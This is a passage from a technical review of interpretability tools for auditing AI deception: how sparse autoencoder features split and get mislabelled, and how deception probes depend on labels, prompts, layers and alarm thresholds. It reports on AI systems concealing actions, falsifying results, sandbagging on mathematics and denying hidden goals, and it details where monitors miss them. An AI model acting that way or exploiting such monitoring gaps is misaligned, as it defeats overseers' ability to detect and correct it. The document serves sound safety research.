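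Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption come from a short-sighted training objective rather than from fundamental limits of autoencoders. Their results support this for absorption, at least on first-letter tasks, where researchers know the right answer. They provide less evidence about whether two teams would find the same features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity settings. The analyst also has to choose five nested sizes instead of one dictionary size. *C²R* (2026) proposes another remedy, a penalty for spreading one concept over several features, which gives analysts another variant to choose from.

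### Concepts with several valid sets of directions

A better training objective can recover the right directions only if they exist in the model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts instead lie along curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the days of the week form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this shape.

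If the loop is a flat circle, many sets of directions can describe it equally well, because the axes of a plane can be drawn at any angle. An autoencoder would need at least three directions, because its activations can't be negative. With more features available, it could give each day its own feature. These dictionaries would look very different to an analyst, although they could all describe the same circle accurately.

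Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. An autoencoder "captures" a shape if one small group of features describes all of it, and "shatters" it if each feature covers a separate stretch. In "dilution", many overlapping features describe the shape together. They trained five types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, on Llama and on average found dilution. Most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit of a year, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected only one of these features could easily miss that it belonged to a representation of time.

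They therefore recommend interpreting groups of features. Their method identifies features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They used it to recover groups for temperature, colours and political bias without specifying these in advance, and they also found a previously undescribed group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

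### One concept, reported at 40% and 90%

In an invented example, an agent conceals something in 1,000 transcripts. A small autoencoder has one feature that is active in 900 of them. A large autoencoder has four, active in 400, 250, 150 and 100, with no overlap. An analyst who inspects only the most frequently active feature in the large autoencoder reports that it catches 40% of the cases, while her colleague with the small autoencoder reports 90%. If their organisation requires a detector to catch at least half of the cases, only the colleague has found one.

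A search for matching features might miss the connection between a broad feature and the narrow ones it splits into. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) consider a broad feature that splits cleanly into narrow ones that keep its direction. The similarity between the broad feature's activations and those of one narrow feature is then √(mᵢ/m), where mᵢ/m is the narrow feature's share of the broad one's squared activation. If all the features are equally strong wherever they are active, the example gives the following values.

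| Feature in the large dictionary | Transcripts | Share of the 1,000 | Similarity to the broad feature's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Second | 250 | 25% | 0.53 |
| Third | 150 | 15% | 0.41 |
| Fourth | 100 | 10% | 0.33 |
| All four together | 900 | 90% | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, none of the four narrow features matches the broad one when they are compared by activations, but all four match it perfectly when compared by directions. Suvorikova and colleagues propose a comparison that divides a feature among its counterparts in the other dictionary. In this example, it would assign 44% of the broad feature to the first narrow one and 11% to the last, so both analysts could see that they are looking at the same thing.

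Absorption would be harder to notice. Suppose the large dictionary instead has a general concealment feature active in 650 transcripts, while a feature for edits to version-control history has absorbed another 250. The analyst finds a feature with the label she was looking for, reports 65%, and has little reason to search further. If she suppresses that feature to test its effect on the agent, the 250 transcripts won't change, and she may wrongly conclude that the concealment in them has a different cause.

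### Magnification, or no fact about the features

On one view, dictionary size is like a microscope's magnification, and the reports of 90% and 40% are as compatible as one biologist's observation of tissue at low power and another's of cells at high power. On this view, the dispute comes from a vague question and ends once both analysts state their dictionary size and whether they mean one feature or the whole group. The stitching experiments support this view, since researchers could exchange groups of features between dictionaries without making the reconstruction worse on average.

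Comparing a larger dictionary to a stronger lens is inaccurate in two ways. A stronger lens should show smaller parts, but the Einstein feature came from a large dictionary and its parts resembled features from a small one. Absorption also removes a piece from the broader feature, whereas zooming in on an object leaves it whole.

Alternatively, there may be no fact about which features the model has, only more and less useful ways of dividing up its activations. Disagreement between analysts would then be a case of non-identifiability, and a more precise question would not settle it. Leask and colleagues do not prove this, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical features exist. Chanin and colleagues put known features into artificial data, and the autoencoder still got them wrong. Bussmann and colleagues built similar data with a tree of features, and their Matryoshka autoencoder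 recovered the tree almost perfectly. Two autoencoders can therefore disagree even when a correct answer exists.

The curved concepts are better evidence for the second view, since several sets of directions can describe the same loop, but the loop itself is still a fact about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features changed between seeds while the region they occupied stayed much the same. The most plausible view is probably that some concepts have their own direction and others have only a region, but nobody has shown which is true of concealment.

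An auditor can still ask which claims hold with or without a canonical list of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims by the evidence they need, from claims that information is present in the activations up to explanations of what the network computes. Probes support the lower claims and interventions support the higher ones, and neither method requires a canonical list.

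| Claim about the model | If size is like magnification | If there is no fact about its features |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations differ between transcripts with and without concealment | Survives | Survives |
| Suppressing a particular direction changes what the agent writes | Survives | Survives |
| It has a concealment feature | Survives if the analyst states the dictionary size | Describes only the autoencoder |
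| It has four concealment features | Survives if the analyst states the dictionary size | Describes only the autoencoder |
| It has no concealment feature | Survives only for the sizes searched | Describes only the autoencoder |

Anthropic found that certain directions in Mythos Preview were active during the cover-ups and influenced the output. That finding holds on either view, but the further idea that the model itself treats concealment as a category depends on there being a fact about what its features are. Monitoring also relies on negative findings, since a transcript passes when the feature is inactive. On both views, that inactivity is weak evidence until someone has checked that a narrower feature was not active instead.

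## Probe design

An auditor can train a probe if she does not want her finding to depend on a learned dictionary. She chooses the property she wants to detect in advance, so she does not have to choose a dictionary size or label features afterwards. She still has to decide what to train the probe on, where in the model to apply it, and how high a score must be before she calls a transcript deceptive.

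Most deception probes use logistic regression. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of several kinds of probe, gives the formula as

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, y is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that make the training labels most probable. The weights form a direction, and a transcript scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

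| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Labels | Which examples have y = 1 |
| Contrasting prompts | Which differences in h go with y, and therefore the direction w |
| Layer | The place in the model that h comes from |
| Token positions | The words at which the analyst records h |
| Classifier | The function on the right-hand side, or the method of finding w |
| Pooling | How scores from many tokens or steps become one score |
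| Alarm threshold | The score above which the analyst reports deception |

### Which examples count as deceptive

Two teams could train deception probes on identical transcripts with opposite labels because they define lying differently. Suppose an analyst instructs a model to lie, but it gives the correct answer anyway. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) labels examples by the instruction, so it counts this answer as deceptive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also counts a true statement as a lie in one dataset if the user asked for false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) would label the same answer honest, because it compares the answer with what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie.

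Such cases are common. In Kumar's main dataset, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe distinguished these examples from honest ones almost as well as it did the successful lies. In the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "deceptive" example scores above a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing would give 0.5. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model has a deceptive prompt, whether or not the model deceives anyone.

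If a lie also requires the model to believe the opposite of what it says, the analyst has to show that the model holds that belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some hidden behaviour. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One was supposed to secretly believe that its user was female, but still assumed a male user in 23% of tests. If such a model denies knowing the user's gender, the denial may be sincere, and a probe that correctly scores it as honest will be marked wrong.

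Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, mostly avoided this problem by training on falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, filtered it with language-model judges, and used a further check by Claude Fable 5 to estimate that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. The true rate could be higher because language models may make the same mistakes as each other, which is also a concern when they label SAE features.

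Labels became a problem again when Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was only 0.63 for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics and denies it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this habit when it answers, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues had observed such models reasoning about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, and took this as evidence that the belief was real. Both groups could be right if the belief depends on the context, but then nobody can tell from the low score alone whether the probe might have missed a lie or the label might have been wrong.

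### The contrasting prompts

Models seldom deceive without encouragement, so analysts usually use prompts to produce the deceptive examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", followed by the beginning of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the". They then gave it the same text with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The facts are identical, so the probe has to learn from whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

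In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompt pair, layer, training facts and token positions. They then used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source of differences in performance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
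|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Two auditors could therefore agree on the model, layer, facts and tokens but get probes of very different quality if each writes their own pair of prompts. Natarajan and colleagues think the prompts matter so much because the probe learns an intent to deceive, and each prompt pair expresses a different intent. Kumar's result suggests a less favourable explanation, that the probe learns whatever distinguishes the two prompts.

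These shares also depend on which options the experiment included. The researchers compared dozens of prompt pairs but only three layers of Gemma (20, 25 and 31). If they had included very early layers, the choice of layer would probably have accounted for a larger share.

### Layer, tokens and classifier

Kumar's experiments on Gemma 3 27B suggest that a probe's performance can depend heavily on its layer. A probe on layer 27 was almost perfect on ordinary text but averaged 0.485 when the model wrote in eight unusual styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm. In a later experiment, a probe on layer 34 with the same kind of training averaged about 0.92 on those styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but the 4B model's average also rose between the two experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, so the layer may not be the whole explanation.

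Analysts often choose the layer where the probe does best on held-out training data. Von Klinski and colleagues found that this rule would have put two published probes on layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. They moved these probes to layers 22 and 36, where they did better on a separate role-play dataset. Both ways of choosing a layer are reasonable.

The token positions determine which moment h describes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out the end of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. Kumar used the last token, when the model has finished its answer. Cooney and colleagues asked the model afterwards whether it had lied and recorded the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Even replications of the same design can use different tokens. Natarajan and colleagues trained on every token except the last five, whereas Cooney and colleagues cut off the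 last five words and trained on the five tokens before the cut.

Natarajan and colleagues did not include a follow-up question among their token rules, so the 0.6% doesn't cover the effect of adding one. On Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, the follow-up probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the standard design. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5. The two probes also had different training data, which may account for some of the gap.

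The simplest alternative to logistic regression is to subtract the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones and use the result as w. At the other extreme, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens together. On Kimi K3, a large open model, the transformer has about 8 million parameters, compared with 43,000 for their set of linear probes. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on that model, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes, but the difference was under 0.05 on most of the other large models.

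Kumar rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. A probe restricted to the activations' main direction of variation scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while one using five such directions scored at least 0.91. However, an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and Kumar's linear probes were almost perfect on the same data. The experiment shows only that the direction useful for detecting deception differs from the one along which the activations vary most.

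### Pooling scores and setting the alarm

A probe usually gives a score for each token or step, and the analyst has to combine these scores. An average can hide a short lie in a long honest answer. Taking the highest score avoids that, but then any single high score in an honest transcript can cause a false alarm. If each step of an honest episode has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, a 20-step episode will set it off 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

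*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests of agents under pressure to leak information. In episodes where the agent never leaked anything, one detector flagged 4.8% of actions, but it flagged at least one action in 61% of episodes. The researchers conclude that a deployed alarm needs a threshold set for whole episodes. When they allowed false alarms in about 5% of ordinary episodes, their probe caught about a third of the episodes with leaks before the first leak.

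The choice of false-alarm rate can also change whether a team flags a particular transcript. Suppose teams A and B use the same probe, which gives a disputed transcript a score of 0.83. Both teams set their thresholds using the same 1,000 honest transcripts. Team A has time to review more alarms, so it accepts a false-alarm rate of 2%. It sets its threshold at 0.79, which 20 honest transcripts exceed, and flags the disputed transcript. Team B accepts only 1%, so it sets its threshold at 0.88, which 10 honest transcripts exceed, and does not flag the disputed transcript.

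Auditors who apply different thresholds to the same probe can often disagree, even when the probe is good. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects when agents falsify their results, with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified episodes at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Every episode above the stricter threshold is also above the looser one, so two auditors using these thresholds would disagree about 37.9% of the falsified episodes.

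A threshold may also give a different false-alarm rate on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a threshold that was set for a rate of at most 10% but gave 18.67% on the test data. Verifying a low rate takes many examples. If an analyst sees no false alarms among n independent honest examples, she needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or at least 59 examples, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. For a rate below 1%, she needs 299.

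Some disagreement at this stage comes from mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. Correcting the code resolves that dispute, but an auditor still has to decide whether to accept a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%.

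### Alarms for rare behaviour

How much an alarm means also depends on how common the behaviour is. Let π be the share of transcripts that are deceptive, s the share of those that the probe catches, and q the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to the surveillance of people, the share of alarms that are correct is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)q]

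The table uses the two thresholds from AgentDecept. It is only an illustration, because the researchers measured false alarms on single turns but detection on whole episodes.

| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | Correct alarms at a 2% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 76% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
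| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The rate in the last row is close to the rate of cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, which was below 0.001% of interactions. At that rate, ten million interactions would include at most 100 cover-ups. If there were 100, the probe would catch about 57 of them at the 2% threshold and raise about 200,000 false alarms.

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but cuts the correct ones by two-thirds, so each alarm is slightly less reliable. With another probe, a stricter threshold could make alarms more reliable, so an auditor has to check each probe.

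The same score can therefore justify different conclusions about two transcripts. If one comes from a small group in which the agent left a file change out of its summary, deception may already be fairly likely, and an alarm from the probe could be enough for an auditor to conclude that the agent was deceptive. If the other is drawn at random from ordinary use, where deception is rare, the alarm is almost certainly false.

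### Whether two probes measure the same thing

Two probes can have similar AUROCs and still detect different things. Von Klinski and colleagues showed this by running published probes on the same data. They asked three models factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then in personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. At first they kept each answer with the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. They then placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt.

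In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, the researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four published probes and the researchers' own.

| What the probe learned from | Answers with their own prompts | Answers under the same persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
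|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The published probes score similarly in the first column and very differently in the second. In the last column they all score below 0.5, which means they rated the correct answer as the lie more often than not. They had apparently learned to detect broken instructions as well as falsehood. von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that their own probe's perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed its training data to separate these properties. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed their tests for such confusions almost perfectly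 but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so there are probably other confusions they haven't found.

Some of this disagreement comes from how teams label statements. A probe that detects whether the model is speaking in character would fail the persona test, because von Klinski and colleagues count an in-character falsehood as a lie. A team that defines deception by intent could reasonably object to that label.

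Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds of deception and compared their scores directly. The scores fell into four groups, with a fifth for control probes on behaviours such as joking. The "concealment" and "overt lie" probes were in the same group, but the correlation within it was only 0.53, so two such probes share about 28% of their variance. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a damaging question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the "overt lie" probe did not.

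An auditor can also compare two probes by their directions, u and v, but the ordinary cosine may mislead her because it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another kind, compared with 56% for the cosine similarity between their weights. An auditor can therefore learn more by running both probes on the transcripts she cares about than by comparing their weights.

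### Narrow and broad training

Ying and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe for one kind generally worked well on the others, but it failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In these lies, the model first gave the answer it judged correct to a science question, then switched to a wrong answer that a supposedly expert user preferred. A probe trained on data from every domain did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though narrow training does not find it.

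Kumar reached a similar conclusion about writing style. Adding four styles to the training data of the 27B probe raised its average score on four other styles to 0.983. Kumar presents this as a recovery from 0.485, but the original probe had already scored 0.921 on those styles at the same layer, so the added data explains only the rise from 0.921.

Kumar also compared the probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses word counts. The baseline scored around 0.5 while the probes were nearly perfect, so the activations contained information that word counts missed. But the baseline evidently could not use the system prompt, which would have given the answer away. The probes may therefore only be detecting traces of the prompt in the activations.

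Hollinsworth and colleagues report the strongest results, using far broader training data. They tested nine open models, including Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, each the largest of its family. The agents had an ordinary task, and some were also told to pursue a hidden one. On two sets of scenarios, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, respectively. The strongest language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

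Steps that an agent took before it began the hidden task counted as honest, even though its prompt already contained the instructions, so a probe could not score highly just by recognising those instructions. This is a better control than Kumar's main dataset had. The published results may still overstate how well the probes would work in an audit. The researchers set each alarm threshold on the test data itself. For BashArena, they also asked the agent about "a hidden side task" after each step, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long episodes. An auditor who did not know what to look for could not choose the question so well.

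The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they test different things. Ying and colleagues show that a probe trained on narrow data can miss a new kind of lie, while Hollinsworth and colleagues show that a probe trained on broad data can work in new settings. Both results support training on varied examples. Neither study shows that a probe will catch a kind of deception unlike anything in its training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that an analyst can never be sure her data covers everything.

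A probe's results can also depend on the model's persona. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe distinguished these denials from honest answers almost perfectly (0.997). In prompts where the user was on the free tier, the model gave similar denials, but the probe caught only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may not believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested only that persona would probably miss the goal.

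### Information the model contains and information it uses

A probe can be accurate because of what it learned in training, even if the activations do not represent the property in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang introduced a test for this in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control task, they assigned each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels can memorise words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and recommended probes with high selectivity.

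An analyst could check a deception probe for memorisation by giving each scenario a random label and seeing whether the probe learns it. The check matters most for large classifiers, such as the transformer with 8 million parameters. Testing the probe on unfamiliar settings also gives some protection, since memorised scenarios would help little there.

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires an intervention. Ying and colleagues intervened on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using 1,024 factual questions. Moving the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth usually made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while moving them along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. Factual questions may have suited the specific directions better. Still, the direction that works best across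 many kinds of deception may not be one the model uses to produce its answers.

To train the AgentDecept probe, researchers ran transcripts of a Gemini agent through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the second model's activations. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 shows that GLM's activations distinguish falsified work from honest work when GLM processes the text, but it cannot show what was happening inside Gemini.

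This limitation may not matter for monitoring. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector can help an audit even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. But an auditor needs much stronger evidence to claim that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot provide it.

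## Naming and scoring features

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoder features get their names only after training, and Anthropic's finding about Mythos Preview depended on those names. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels and use a numerical score to decide which to trust.

### From top passages to a score

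The labelling model reads the passages on which a feature is most active, often ten. A second language model is then given the label but not the activations, and predicts how the feature will behave on a set of passages. The analyst scores the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

There are several ways to measure the match. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

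- Simulation: the scoring model predicts how active the feature will be, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection: the scoring model decides which passages activate the feature. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.
- Fuzzing: the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. This score is also an AUROC.
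- Purity: the scoring model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label. The score is high if the feature is most active on the passages that express it clearly.

All four measure only how well a label predicts activity, not whether the feature affects what the model does.

### How much a score depends on the procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a feature would keep its score if another competent team computed it. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with between 100 and 267 features in each comparison. They varied four choices one at a time:

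- the corpus, or body of text: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw of examples: five draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 most active
- the labelling model: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original label and three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of scores between different features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score when the choice changes. An ICC near 1 means the score mostly reflects the feature. If the ICC is near 0, two scores for the same feature differ about as much as scores for two unrelated features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each table cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

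| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label has little effect on its simulation or detection score. Drawing ten new passages changes the simulation score so much that the score carries almost no information about the feature. Fuzzing scores are unreliable under every choice, including paraphrasing. The paraphrasing results for simulation and detection may slightly overstate how stable those scores are, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for simulation on Pythia fell from 0.86 to 0.80.

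We can use the ICC to estimate how often two auditors will disagree about which features to keep. Suppose they score the same features and each keeps only those that score above the median. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the auditors disagree about a given feature with probability arccos(ICC)/π. This is 17% for an ICC of 0.86 and 50%, the rate expected by chance, for an ICC of zero.

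Researchers also use these scores to compare types of autoencoder, for instance to argue that a new type learns more interpretable features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type and from the four choices. The type accounted for at most about 15%, and the corpus alone accounted for more than the type in every case. These shares are approximate and come from one layer of each model and a single scoring model. Still, when a paper reports better labels for a new autoencoder, the improvement may come from the choice of text, so Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist of details to report.

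### Steady averages and changing lists

Average scores can hide this instability. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, and changing the labelling model moved it by less than 0.01. The list of highest-scoring features changed much more. When the researchers drew new passages, the ten features with the highest simulation scores shared, on average, fewer than one feature with the previous ten, about what random selection would give. When they only paraphrased the labels, about nine of the top ten features for detection on Pythia stayed the same. An analyst who picks the ten best-labelled features for closer study could therefore get an almost entirely different list from a new draw of passages.

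The average simulation score on Pythia also varied across the five draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. Ranked by average score, the draws came out in the same order on Apertus, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so something in how the passages were selected or arranged probably raised or lowered all the scores together. Such a shift lowers the ICC even if every feature keeps its rank, so the ICC values near zero may make simulation look worse than it is. But it can't explain the changes in the top ten, because a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking.

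Labels can also be much more stable than their scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Two teams could give this feature the same label, yet one would report it as well explained and the other would discard it.

### When a new corpus changes the label

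When a feature's label changes with the corpus, the change may reveal something real about the feature, whereas a change caused by a random draw is noise. For one Pythia feature, the labelling model described bacterial species and infection on the Pile, and computer viruses on GitHub code. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79 respectively, so each label worked well on its own corpus. The feature may respond to a broad idea of infection, but an analyst with only the code corpus could reasonably have reported a malware feature.

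Another feature's label concerned products, services and technical processes on the Pile, but "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia. The simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Someone searching for features related to concealment would probably have looked more closely at the Wikipedia label and ignored the other.

Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that specialised features explain the whole effect, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text. Their experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the corpus itself, because changing the corpus also changes the passages, and new passages alone can change a score. Drawing several samples from each corpus would separate the two causes.

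### Labels for networks with random weights

Even a reliable score would not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

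On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. Fuzzing was the least reliable score in the later tests on Pythia-160M and Apertus. However, averaging over 100 features removes much of the noise, and Heap and colleagues got similar results with detection.

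A network with random weights can produce features with good labels because its input already has structure. Each word gets the same list of numbers whenever it occurs, and any one word is rare. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is again a sum of a few directions. An autoencoder can recover some of these, and a language model can label them. When the researchers removed the structure by giving each occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. A real transformer does more than multiply by one matrix, and the researchers leave open which mechanism matters most.

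The features of the random networks were mostly simple. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the random networks H stayed low, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. The label scores did not pick up this difference.

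The experiment shows that a high average score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. The labels may still be correct, since a feature that responds only to the word "hide" is correctly labeled "the word 'hide'" whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues also do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. An auditor with a feature labeled "concealment" can usefully check whether it responds to concealment described in many different ways or only to a few words that often appear in such passages.

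### Labels that fail on new text

Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature becomes active. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of features, this way. One label, for a feature of Gemma 2 9B, described coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A language model given this label wrote a text about adding a button to a web page, and the feature's activation on that text was zero. The researchers' own label named the Dart programming language and some of its components. A text written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the highest value in Neuronpedia's records (80.6).

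GPT-5 labeled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs that end in "-s". A sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report produced no activation. A sentence listing film titles with the word "Hates" produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. Both failed labels were too broad, but they were true of the text that activated their features, since Dart is a programming language and "hates" is a verb ending in "-s". A reader who saw only the top passages could easily have accepted them.

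The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their method, but such failures were common. One test checked whether new text written from a label activates the feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21%, GPT-5's labels scored 39%, and labels from a model that He and colleagues had trained using this kind of feedback scored 46%.

A label can predict fairly well where a feature activates in existing text, yet fail as a guide for writing new text that activates it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, measured both on several models, using ten features from each layer they studied. At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.65 for prediction but only 0.09 for generating text that activated the feature. The numbers are rough with so few features, but the gap appeared in nearly every layer. Existing text that fits a label's broad description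 often also contains the feature's true, narrower trigger, so the label can predict activity without identifying that trigger.

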